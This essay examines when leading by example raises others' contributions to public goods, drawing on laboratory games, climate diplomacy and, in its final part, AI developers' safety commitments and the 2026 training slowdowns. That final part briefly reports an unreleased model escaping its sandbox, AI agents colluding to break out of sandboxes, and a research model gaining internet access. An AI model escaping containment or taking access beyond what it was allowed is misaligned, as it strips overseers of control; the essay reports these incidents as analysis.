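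Differences in returns make the disagreement about fairness even sharper than differences in wealth do. If all four members give everything, those with the high return earn 64 tokens and those with the low return earn 32. To equalize earnings, high-return members would have to give nine times as much as low-return members. Under that rule, each member can earn at most about 36 tokens, which happens when high-return members give all 20 of their tokens and low-return members give about 2. The group then earns 142 tokens instead of 192, but low-return members are better off than if everyone had given everything, so they have good reason to insist on equal earnings, while high-return members have good reason to insist on equal contributions.

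Groups without a leader gave an average of 7.2 tokens per member, compared with 9.2 when the experimenters chose a high-return member to lead and 8.2 when they chose a low-return member. Neither increase was statistically significant, although contributions fell more slowly over time in groups with a leader. Yu and Kocher describe the effects as small, but 9.2 is more than a quarter higher than 7.2. By their own calculation, they needed 63 groups in each condition to detect such a difference reliably, and they had 11 or 12. There could still be a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

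When a high-return leader gave one more token, the other high-return member gave about 0.6 more, but low-return followers gave only about 0.15 more. When a low-return leader gave one more token, low-return followers gave about 0.3 more, and high-return followers didn't respond significantly more strongly. High-return members gave about two and a half times as much as low-return members when nobody led, but when a low-return member led, high-return members gave roughly as much as the leader or less.

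Followers thus seem to have picked whichever rule let them give less. Low-return followers could tell themselves that a leader with twice their return ought to give more than they did, and high-return followers that matching a low-return leader's gift was enough. Yu and Kocher call these views of fairness self-serving and blame them for much of the leaders' lack of success.

Given these responses, only high-return leaders gain by setting an example. A high-return leader who gives one more token loses 0.2 after her own return, but her followers add about 0.9 tokens between them, which brings her another 0.72. A low-return leader, like any leader in a group of four with a return of 0.4, needs each follower to add half a token for her to break even. Her followers add only about 0.3 each, so she loses about 0.24 on every extra token.

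### Volunteers with little to gain

In a fourth version of the experiment, members could volunteer to lead, and the computer picked one at random if several did. Groups had a leader in 74% of rounds. Members gave an average of 9.7 tokens when someone led, compared with 7.2 in groups that played without leaders, but only 4.6 when nobody volunteered. Across all rounds, the average was 8.4, and the difference from 7.2 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.5). Offering people the chance to lead lowers contributions if nobody takes it, perhaps because each member concludes that the others don't intend to cooperate.

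Low-return volunteers set the best examples. In the first five rounds, groups led by one gave 12.5 tokens per member, compared with 10.2 when the volunteer had a high return (*p* < 0.01). Followers of low-return volunteers gave a little more, but the increase was much smaller than the leader's. A stronger response might have been expected, because going first is harder to explain by self-interest when a member gets so little from the good. Low-return followers gave 25% less than a low-return leader whom the experimenters had appointed, and 52% less than one who had volunteered.

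Low-return members earned 23 tokens a round when they led, 30 when they followed and 24 when nobody led. A third of them volunteered to lead in the first round, but fewer did as the game went on and they noticed that leading earned them less. High-return members earned 35 tokens when they led and 28 when nobody did, so they kept volunteering at about the same rate. Usually no more than about 40% of them volunteered, though, because they earned 40 tokens when someone else led.

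So the volunteers with the least to gain set the strongest example, but they are also the first to stop. Members with more to gain can keep leading without a loss, but mainly people like themselves follow their example. Yu and Kocher tested groups with two high-return and two low-return members. A high-return leader might do better in a group where most followers also have high returns, and worse where most don't.

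Other experiments give stronger support for asking the best-placed member to lead. Yu and Kocher cite three in which groups contributed more when the members whose contributions cost them less or achieved more went first. Members in those games didn't differ in how much they enjoyed the result. The rest of the group can accept a member's reason for giving more if her token does more good for everyone, but if she merely enjoys the good more, she may look as if she is giving for her own benefit.

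Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, found something similar in groups without a leader. They varied how many tokens players had and how productive each player's contributions were. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation, but players did best overall when the more productive ones also had more tokens. When less productive players had more tokens, cooperation quickly broke down. Unequal wealth is therefore less of an obstacle to cooperation when the more productive people are richer, and a rich leader who is also the most productive may meet less resentment than the experiments on wealth alone suggest.

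### Leaders of higher rank

A leader can have higher status than her followers but the same endowment and return. In that case, whether group members aim to give equal amounts, give equal shares of their endowments or end up with equal earnings, they must all make the same gift, so a follower can copy the leader without first deciding which of these is fair.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, Kumru and Vesterlund (2010) gave some participants higher status than others and varied who gave first. Low-status followers tended to copy high-status leaders, which encouraged those leaders to give. Total contributions were higher when the high-status person gave first. Fundraisers may therefore be right to ask prominent people first, even if those people are no richer or better informed than anyone else.

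Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, put one member of each group in a central position where all the others could see their contributions. This central player had either the best or the worst score on a trivia quiz. The others followed the central player's contributions more closely when that player had the best score. They had no reason to think that the quiz winner knew more about the value of the public good, so they seem to have paid attention to rank for its own sake.

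Rank outside the laboratory usually comes with other advantages. In *Leadership and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Jack and Recalde (2015) asked villagers in rural Bolivia to contribute to teaching materials for local schools. Contributions rose when elected local authorities gave first, partly because people gave more when they had to lead. Elected authorities may also know more about what the schools need, and their neighbours may want to stay on good terms with them, so a village experiment can't isolate the effect of rank as a quiz can. Yu and Kocher count this study among those with weak average effects.

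Nguyen and Kim, in *The Ripple Effect of Managerial Behavior*, ran the standard game in 320 small firms in Vietnam, typically with about seven employees. Managers played first, in groups of three. Each had 50 points, and the researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally. About a month or more later, employees played the same game. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to four conditions. In the first, employees saw no example. In the second, they saw what their own manager had given but did not know whose choice it was. In the third, they also knew it was their manager's. In the fourth, they saw the choice of a manager from another firm.

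Managers gave 24.7 points on average, and employees gave 18.4. Managers gave 3 to 4 points more if they knew their own staff would see their choice than if nobody would. It made no significant difference whether the staff would know who had made the choice, so the managers can't have been thinking only of how they would look. When the audience was another firm's staff, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

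Employees responded to the examples, but most strongly when they didn't know that the choice was their own manager's. In firms where employees saw no example, they still gave about 0.25 points more for each extra point their manager gave. This figure rose by 0.48 when they saw their manager's choice without being told whose it was, and by 0.35 when the manager was named. The difference between the two increases is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Nguyen and Kim suggest that employees suspect a named manager of giving to look good, but see an anonymous gift as sincere.

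If this explanation is right, it is hard to see why employees responded so much more to an unnamed example than to a stranger's (*p* = 0.008). Employees who saw an unnamed example knew only that some manager had made the choice, believing that employees wouldn't learn who it was. Employees who saw a stranger's example knew nearly the same thing, yet their increase was only 0.18 points, which could be chance. Some employees may have guessed that the unnamed example came from their own boss, but then the manager's identity was not really hidden.

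Nguyen and Kim also report that firms whose managers gave more in the game had higher sales per employee a year later, especially where the staff had seen the example. In the firms that saw an unnamed example, sales per employee were 6.58 units higher for each point the manager gave. If the units are thousands of dollars, as in their figures from before the experiment, giving seven more points would have doubled sales per employee from about $44,000. An effect that large is difficult to believe, since one choice in a game is unlikely to have caused it. The evidence from Vietnam is stronger on how managers act when their staff are watching than on how the firm does afterwards.

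## What can a first mover do besides giving first?

Most of the leaders so far gave a fixed amount and then did nothing more, however the followers responded. A few could also exclude members of the group, and the rich players in Venice sometimes went last and made up the shortfall. A leader can also make its contribution depend on what the others do.

### Paying part of someone else's cost

Varian studied a game in which two people offer to pay a share of each other's contributions before either gives. Suppose Bob were as keen on lighting as Sally, so that both get a benefit of 3 ln *G* and they buy 1.5 units each. Sally now offers to refund 1 cent of every dollar Bob spends. Bob wants to keep buying until the last dollar of lighting is worth 99 cents to him, which happens at 3.03 units. Sally still pays full price, and at that total another dollar of lighting is worth less than a dollar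 to her, so she buys nothing. Bob buys all 3.03 units and Sally refunds him 0.03, which is her whole bill, down from 1.5 without the offer.

In the original example, where Bob's benefit is only 2 ln *G*, she has to offer slightly more than a third of his cost before he will take over the buying. This still saves her money, because she pays 1 instead of 3.

| | Total | Sally pays | Bob pays | Sally's payoff | Bob's payoff |
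|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give at once | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| Sally leads and gives nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.08 | −0.61 |
| Only Sally offers a subsidy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Both offer subsidies | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.22 |

Bob can make offers too. Suppose he pays 20% of Sally's cost and she pays 50% of his. A dollar of lighting then costs Sally 80 cents if she buys it and 50 cents if he does, so she would rather he bought it, and she can get him to by raising her offer. Bob pays 50 cents if he buys and 20 cents if she does, so he has the same reason to raise his. Each gains by outbidding the other as long as the two shares sum to less than 1. If they sum to more than 1, buying is cheaper than subsidizing, and both want to cut their offers. If they sum to exactly 1, neither cares who buys.

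Bob ends up offering to pay 40% of Sally's cost, and Sally offers to pay 60% of his. Each dollar of lighting then costs her 60 cents and him 40 cents, whoever buys it. At those prices both want 5 units, the efficient amount. Economists call this a Lindahl allocation, in which each person pays a personal price per unit, the prices add up to the full cost, and everyone wants the same total at their own price.

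The subsidy game produces an efficient total but leaves Bob worse off. He gets 1.22, compared with 2.20 when he and Sally give at the same time without subsidies, so he would vote against introducing the game. Once Sally can subsidize him, however, he gains nothing by declining to make his own offer, because she would then leave him with 0.20.

The game also needs much enforcement. Each person has to see what the other spends, and the offers have to bind, because Sally would rather keep her money once Bob has bought the lamps. With three or more people, each would like somebody else to pay the subsidies. In Varian's solution, Sally sets the rate at which Bob subsidizes Carol, Bob sets the rate at which Carol subsidizes Sally, and so on. That restores efficiency in theory, but people would have to pay at rates they didn't choose, which is hard to arrange without an authority over the group.

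### Promising to match

A matching promise works much the same way, except that the money goes to the public good instead of the other contributor. If Sally adds 50 cents for every dollar Bob gives, a dollar's worth of lighting costs him 67 cents, just as it would if she refunded a third of his spending. So a keen leader can do better by promising to match than by following Varian's strategy of giving nothing. She gets 2.30 instead of 2.08, Bob gets 0.20 instead of −0.61, and the total returns to 3.

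Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, showed that identical people who know everything about each other will provide the efficient amount through matching, without coercion. He later considered two objections. Sally has no obvious reason to pay her match once Bob has given, and Bob has no obvious reason to accept her offer when he could make one himself, since whoever makes the offer gets most of the gain.

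Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, answered the first objection by arguing that people deal with each other repeatedly. A leader who breaks a promise gains once, but nobody believes the next promise. This argument relies on reputation, which the model leaves out. He found the second objection more serious and changed the model so that everyone announces a matching rate at the same time and nobody has the advantage of going first.

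Matching works less well in large groups if people want more of the public good when they are richer. In one of Guttman's examples, each of 100 people would have to match the others' contributions dollar for dollar for the group to reach the efficient amount. Each offers only about 33 cents per dollar if they spend 1% of their income on the good, and his formula gives about 5 cents if they spend 10%. Each person also has to know what the others gave, what they promised and how they respond to price. Collecting this information gets harder as the group grows, while the benefit to each member shrinks. Guttman suggested that an organizer could collect it and run the matching for everyone.

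His experiment, reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, favoured this theory over the standard one, because people gave more when others gave more. But conditional cooperators do that even when no one has promised to match their gifts, so the result is only modest support for matching. Another reason for caution is that Huck advises fundraisers against using large gifts to match those of well-off donors, which suggests that such donors respond to price less strongly than the theory requires.

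### Promising to do more if others do

Sally could also offer to pay for 1.2 units if Bob pays for 3.8, and to give nothing otherwise. If Bob refuses, he has to buy 2 units alone and gets −0.61, so a selfish Bob accepts and gets −0.58. The total is then efficient, and Sally gets 3.63, more than in any row of the table.

A real neighbour might well turn this down. Offering to split the cost of 5 units equally would be safer. It would still give Sally 2.33 and Bob 0.72, leaving both better off than if she had led by giving nothing.

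Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, found that the division of the gains does matter. In their laboratory groups, a leader could promise to contribute on condition that the three followers did. They had in mind the Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target every five years and can make part of it conditional. Contributions rose when the promise was credible and when keeping it would make a substantial difference to the followers. Both effects were significant only if the leader didn't take a disproportionate share of the gains. This is consistent with the Nottingham experiment, where followers gave up money to punish leaders who left them with most of the cost.

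A conditional promise needs enforcement that makes Sally pay if Bob does and refuse if he doesn't. If Bob buys nothing, Sally would rather break her promise and buy 3 units herself, and if he expects that, he won't accept even a fair offer. They also need a way to measure whether he has met the condition.

With several followers, it also matters what the leader's promise depends on. Hovi's *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* describes an experiment designed to compare unconditional first gifts with conditional ones, in which a computer automatically carries out the leader's promise. The leader's contribution depends on the followers' average contribution in one version and on the smallest in another. If the average is used, one follower can give little while two generous ones keep the average up. Using the minimum prevents this, but then a single follower who refuses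 to give can deprive the group of the leader's money.

Governments have no such computer, and they have to win over voters abroad as well as ministers. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three public opinion experiments in ten high-emitting countries. A foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy only if it was unconditional. Conditional pledges seemed better suited to winning support at home. Negotiators might still respond to a conditional offer that doesn't win over the public, so this doesn't contradict the laboratory result, but it suggests that such offers work through bargaining and not by inspiring people.

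### Acting before a negotiation

Environmental groups often urge their own government to cut emissions first and set an example. Michael Hoel argued in 1991 that this can backfire. In his model, one country cuts more than its own interest requires, and the others respond by cutting less. According to Brandt's *Unilateral actions* (2003), Hoel concluded that total emissions would at best fall by less than the leader's cut, and might even rise.

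The worst case arises when the countries go on to negotiate. Each country can demand more the better it would do if the talks failed, and a country that has already acted has left the others better off if they do fail.

Suppose an inland country gains 1 from each unit of emissions that anyone cuts, and a coastal country gains 8. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and neither can pay the other. Without a deal, the inland country cuts 1 and the coastal country cuts 8 whatever the other does, so there is no ordinary crowding out. If they negotiate, suppose they choose the cuts that maximize the product of their gains from the deal, a standard rule called the Nash bargaining solution.

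| Before the talks | Inland country cuts | Coastal country cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 3.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Inland country commits to cutting 3 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Coastal country commits to cutting 12 | 2.4 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

In the second row, the inland country commits in advance to the same cut it would have agreed to in the talks. The coastal country would now get a payoff of 56 instead of 40 if the talks failed, so it demands better terms. The inland country ends up cutting more than it planned, yet emissions are higher than if it had waited.

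The third row shows that the result depends on who acts early. When the keener country acts early, it again gets a worse deal, but the total rises. Countries that volunteer to lead on climate are often the ones that care most about it, so Hoel's worst case may be less common than his warning suggests.

Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Successful Leadership in Global Public Good Provision*, point out that the worst case can't occur if every efficient agreement involves the same total. For example, any efficient deal that Bob and Sally both pay towards buys 5 units, so Sally's earlier behaviour affects only how much each of them pays. If they share the gains from a deal equally, Sally pays for about 4.3 units when neither has committed to anything. She pays for 4.6 if she has committed to buying 4, and for only 2.0 if she has committed to buying nothing without a deal. A leader who expects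 to negotiate therefore has a selfish reason to hold back.

### Why other countries might follow anyway

In Hoel's model, countries know each other's costs, and no country can make cutting emissions cheaper or more attractive for another. Later work dropped these assumptions. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018) collects nine ways the rest of the world might react to a leader's cuts, three harmful and six helpful.

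Free riding is one of the three harmful reactions. In their model, followers cancel a share *b*/(*b* + *c*) of the leader's cut, where *b* is how fast the benefit of further cuts falls and *c* is how fast their cost rises. If *b* and *c* are equal, followers cancel half of the cut. The other two reactions happen through markets, even if no government changes its policy. When the leader burns less fuel, the world fuel price falls and others burn more. Factories with high emissions also move to countries with weaker rules.

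The leader may help by developing technology that others can use, finding out which policies work, or showing that cutting emissions costs less than people feared. Its cuts may also signal what it knows, persuade others to reciprocate, or establish a norm that others want to be seen following.

Schwerhoff and colleagues concluded that it is not yet known whether the helpful reactions outweigh the harmful ones, because hardly anyone has measured the helpful ones. They did conclude that countries make good leaders if they are good at developing technology and policy, have the trust of other countries, and have economies like those of the biggest emitters. Size matters less than one might expect, because a small country with a strict policy can teach others as much about the policy's cost as a large one can. However, a smaller share of a large country's emissions cuts is offset by higher emissions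 abroad.

Cheaper technology needs the least enforcement of these mechanisms. A follower that buys cheap solar panels serves its own interest, so the leader doesn't have to check on it or threaten it. But the technology has to be visible and available to others. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite a study by Bosetti and De Cian, which found that after an initial period the technology effect was stronger than free riding and the fall in fuel prices combined.

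*Leadership and Climate Policy* (Mideksa, 2021) combines technology, signalling and crowding out in one model. If crowding out is complete, a leader who makes large emission cuts to prove that they are cheap does not increase total cuts, because the follower cuts less by the same amount. Technology that lowers the follower's costs can still increase the total, but even then leadership makes the world as a whole better off only if the cost saving is large enough.

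Mideksa uses the model to explain why governments made opposite commitments. The European Union bound itself to a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, which may have signalled low costs, and its policies helped Chinese manufacturers learn to make solar panels. The US Senate resolved in 1997 not to accept any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, which looks more like the leader in Varian's model, who commits to little. These explanations fit the facts, but so do simpler ones, such as that European voters may have cared more.

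Signalling is more demanding than sharing technology, because the leader has to do enough to rule out a bluff. In an example based on the model of Schwerhoff and colleagues, each country gains 1 from every unit cut by either of them, and a unit costs 3 if costs are high and less than 1 if they are low. The leader knows which is true and can make part of its one-unit cut early. Suppose a leader with high costs cuts a fraction *k* early, tricks the follower into cutting a full unit, and then stops. It gets 1 + *k* − 3*k*, so it gains from bluffing if *k* is below a half. An early cut of at least half a unit is therefore convincing, provided that others can verify it and the leader can't reverse it.

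The signal also has to be informative about the follower's own costs. Brandt showed that if countries' costs are unrelated, each country wants the others to believe its costs are high, because they will then do more. A country gains by revealing low costs only if its low costs imply that the others' costs are low too.

Concern for fairness can also lead people to follow. In Buchholz and Sandler's model, a follower who dislikes giving less than the leader may give more when the leader does. But a follower who simply cares about the leader's welfare always gives less in response, because the more the leader has given, the less either of them would benefit from another unit.

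Even if leadership can work, the countries that try it may be disappointed. Brandt noted that when countries have different estimates of how strongly others will respond, the one with the highest estimate is most likely to go first. Its estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that auction winners have often overvalued the prize.

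## Have the early safety commitments of leading AI developers raised or replaced the efforts of others?

Safety in AI development is partly a public good. If one company stops its AI system from helping people make biological weapons, everyone is safer, including that company's competitors. Since 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has tried to get more of this good by making safety commitments first and hoping its rivals would follow. Unusually for a first mover, it has also published its own assessment of whether they did.

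### Who followed, and what else could have moved them

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19 of that year. The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning devastation caused directly by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's obligations depended on its models' capabilities. For example, a model that could help people create dangerous weapons would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause.

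Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* stressed that the company was adopting these rules unilaterally and wanted every leading developer to adopt similar ones. When it announced the policy, Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended this hope to countries. (Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

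OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including these three, promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress shortly before the Paris summit.

In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months and published only days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have influenced it as much as Anthropic's example did.

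Governments were also pressing for these policies from the start. In 2023 a UK government paper set out practices for developers that included fixing risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It also listed six other practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, that many leading companies had committed to in July, two months before Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was therefore the first to publish this kind of policy, but at a time when all the leading companies were under pressure to produce something like it.

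The frameworks' dates don't show how much influence came from Anthropic and how much from the governments. Their contents don't either, because the British government also asked for the thresholds and matching safeguards that the frameworks share. Anthropic probably made OpenAI's framework come sooner, since a company without a policy can use a rival's as a template and is embarrassed not to have its own. It is much less clear that, without Anthropic's example, OpenAI would have had no framework by the Paris summit.

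### Why a similar document isn't equal effort

In a laboratory, an experimenter can count the tokens that followers give. A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, and the company can change it. Two companies with nearly identical frameworks may spend very different amounts on safety, and one company may do more or less from year to year while its framework keeps the same title.

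The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company relaxed the timetable for its full assessments of a model from every three months to every six months of accumulated improvements. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed its next level of security, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that month.

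The company had what may well be good reasons for both changes. Frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests, and it thought people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. But measuring effort by counting the companies with a framework would have missed both changes.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles the risk of AI persuasion through its other policies, and AI that improves itself has become one of three areas for which it requires formal tests and safeguards. It is hard to tell from the document whether these changes amount to more effort or less.

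Anthropic has one better piece of evidence that others followed. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Building and running these takes engineers and computing power, so they are a real contribution, unlike a document. But this is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and it doesn't name the companies, which may have acted because their own models were becoming more dangerous.

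### Did Anthropic know something its rivals didn't?

Hermalin's leader persuades followers by making a sacrifice that would not be worthwhile if the news were bad. Anthropic's 2023 promise doesn't meet this test. It required a pause only if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards, and the company later recalled that models at the time were essentially chat interfaces. A company that privately thought the danger was remote would have sacrificed even less by making the same promise, because it would never have expected to pause.

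Anthropic hoped to send a stronger signal once a model crossed an important threshold. The company would introduce the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This plan is close to Hermalin's theory, except that Anthropic would offer evidence as well as an example. By Anthropic's own account, the plan mostly failed because the company did not know whether its models had crossed the thresholds.

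Biological weapons were the clearest case. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company introduced the safeguards as a precaution. A rival could infer from this only that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, which the rival probably knew from its own models.

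Anthropic's example was more informative about cost. Before May 2025, a developer could reasonably fear that strong safeguards would ruin its product. Anthropic adopted them alone and at what it calls "reasonable costs". Schwerhoff and colleagues expected countries that cut emissions early to provide this kind of evidence. Evidence about cost may explain the spread of classifiers better than any message about danger, but it doesn't extend to the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

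### What the companies do when a rival does less

Leading AI developers' written policies commit them to raise or lower their safety efforts as others do. If early commitments had replaced the efforts of others, some rival would instead have done less because Anthropic was doing more.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has said that if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when another developer has none. If people can get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to provide them. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective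 than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI. The clause's conditions are stricter than the one-sentence version that drew the criticism. But a single careless developer could still trigger the clause, and staying more protective than the most careless company is a low standard.

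Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever others did. An appendix replaced these with promises that depend on what competitors do. The table compares the new promises with OpenAI's clause.

| Company | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
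| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Must match or exceed them, and delay its models until it does |
| Anthropic | One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
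| Anthropic | Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone | Must delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |

All but the last of these are the rules of a conditional cooperator. The last resembles a rich donor's promise to give as long as she stays rich. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so Anthropic is no longer bound by the promise if even one company refuses to cooperate or can't prove that it does. The appendix was still part of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

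None of this rules out crowding out in practice. A company might hire fewer safety researchers because it can read Anthropic's published work, without saying so in its framework. Detecting this would require comparing safety spending before and after Anthropic's commitments, and the industry's rapid growth would make that comparison hard to interpret.

### When safety costs customers

Neither Varian's model nor Hermalin's includes competition. Sally doesn't lose customers to Bob by paying for a street lamp, but a developer that delays an AI model to make it safer may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't.

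Suppose two developers each decide whether to delay their next model. Delaying costs a developer 2 but lowers a shared risk, which is worth 3 to each of them. If only one delays, the other also takes business worth 4 from it. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Other company delays | Other company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4 | −3 |
| Carry on | 7 | 0 |

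Without the lost business, each company would delay regardless of what the other did, because it would gain 3 and give up 2. With the lost business, each does better by carrying on regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both delayed to the nothing they get if neither does. A company that delays first ends up with −3 and doesn't change the other's decision.

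The outcome is different if falling behind hurts a company more than getting ahead helps it. Suppose a company that carries on alone gains only 0.5 from its rival's delay, perhaps because it lacks the computers to serve many more customers. It then gets 3.5 by carrying on and 4 by delaying too, so it follows. The leader can predict this, so it is willing to delay first. In a competitive industry, whether others follow a safety commitment depends partly on how much they could gain by ignoring it.

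Anthropic's stated reasons for the February decision fit the version in which nobody follows. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade others, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could easily meet the highest requirements alone.

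According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

The argument has some force, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it, and if they all do, they all carry on. The argument also suggests that in 2023 Anthropic overestimated how far others would follow its lead, as Brandt would expect of anyone who goes first.

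Many critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old policy in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but chose to be open about the problem instead.

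Openness was better than that alternative, but it doesn't address the critics' point about other companies. Anthropic's board could always change the policy after consulting a separate trust, so the promise was never as binding as it sounded. One board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Schelling's house buyer gained his advantage by binding himself, and the next developer to promise a pause will have to explain why its promise is more binding than Anthropic's was.

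### The slowdowns of 2026

Within a year of this retreat, both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed the training of new models. OpenAI slowed down first.

In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

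OpenAI was reacting to what it had learned about its own models, so this wasn't imitation. But the slowdown is some evidence that OpenAI's framework affects what the company does. The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development, and OpenAI cited that threshold when it slowed down. If Anthropic's policy helped bring about OpenAI's framework in 2023, it may have contributed a little to the slowdown in 2026, though the incident might have forced OpenAI to act anyway.

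In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was under several kinds of pressure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. The discussion followed resignations, public warnings from former researchers and reports of AI agents working together to break out of their sandboxes. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

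That shortage makes it harder to see the slowdown as a sacrifice. A company that can't serve all its customers gains less from a rival's delay, and it may lose less by slowing its own training if it can use some of the training computers to serve customers. Its situation would then be closer to the version of the example in which companies follow each other.

Altman soon supported Amodei's call in public. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he told Fortune companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a joint plan. Two days later, he accepted that the shift to safety would have a cost but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, Kanchwala writes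 in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman also said that pacing AI development didn't mean stopping innovation.

Agreeing with a rival's essay takes little effort, so these statements are weak evidence that Amodei had changed what OpenAI did. The pause that followed is better evidence of effort. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discloses that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. But this pause, too, had a cause inside OpenAI, where a research model had gained limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded from the July incident that isolated environments alone couldn't contain such models.

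Anthropic followed in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's disclosure that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its security against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He said no incident had prompted it.

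Of all the steps taken since 2023, Anthropic's training delay comes closest to the leader's contribution in the theory. It was costly, voluntary and public. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, so that promise can't have caused the delay. It is unclear whether Anthropic was leading or following, since OpenAI had already paused twice. Outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have started. Because Amodei revealed the delay only on November 30, rivals have had almost no time to respond.

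OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared the same day, too soon to be a reply. It proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass a series of agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI described its own pause as harmful to its competitive position and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

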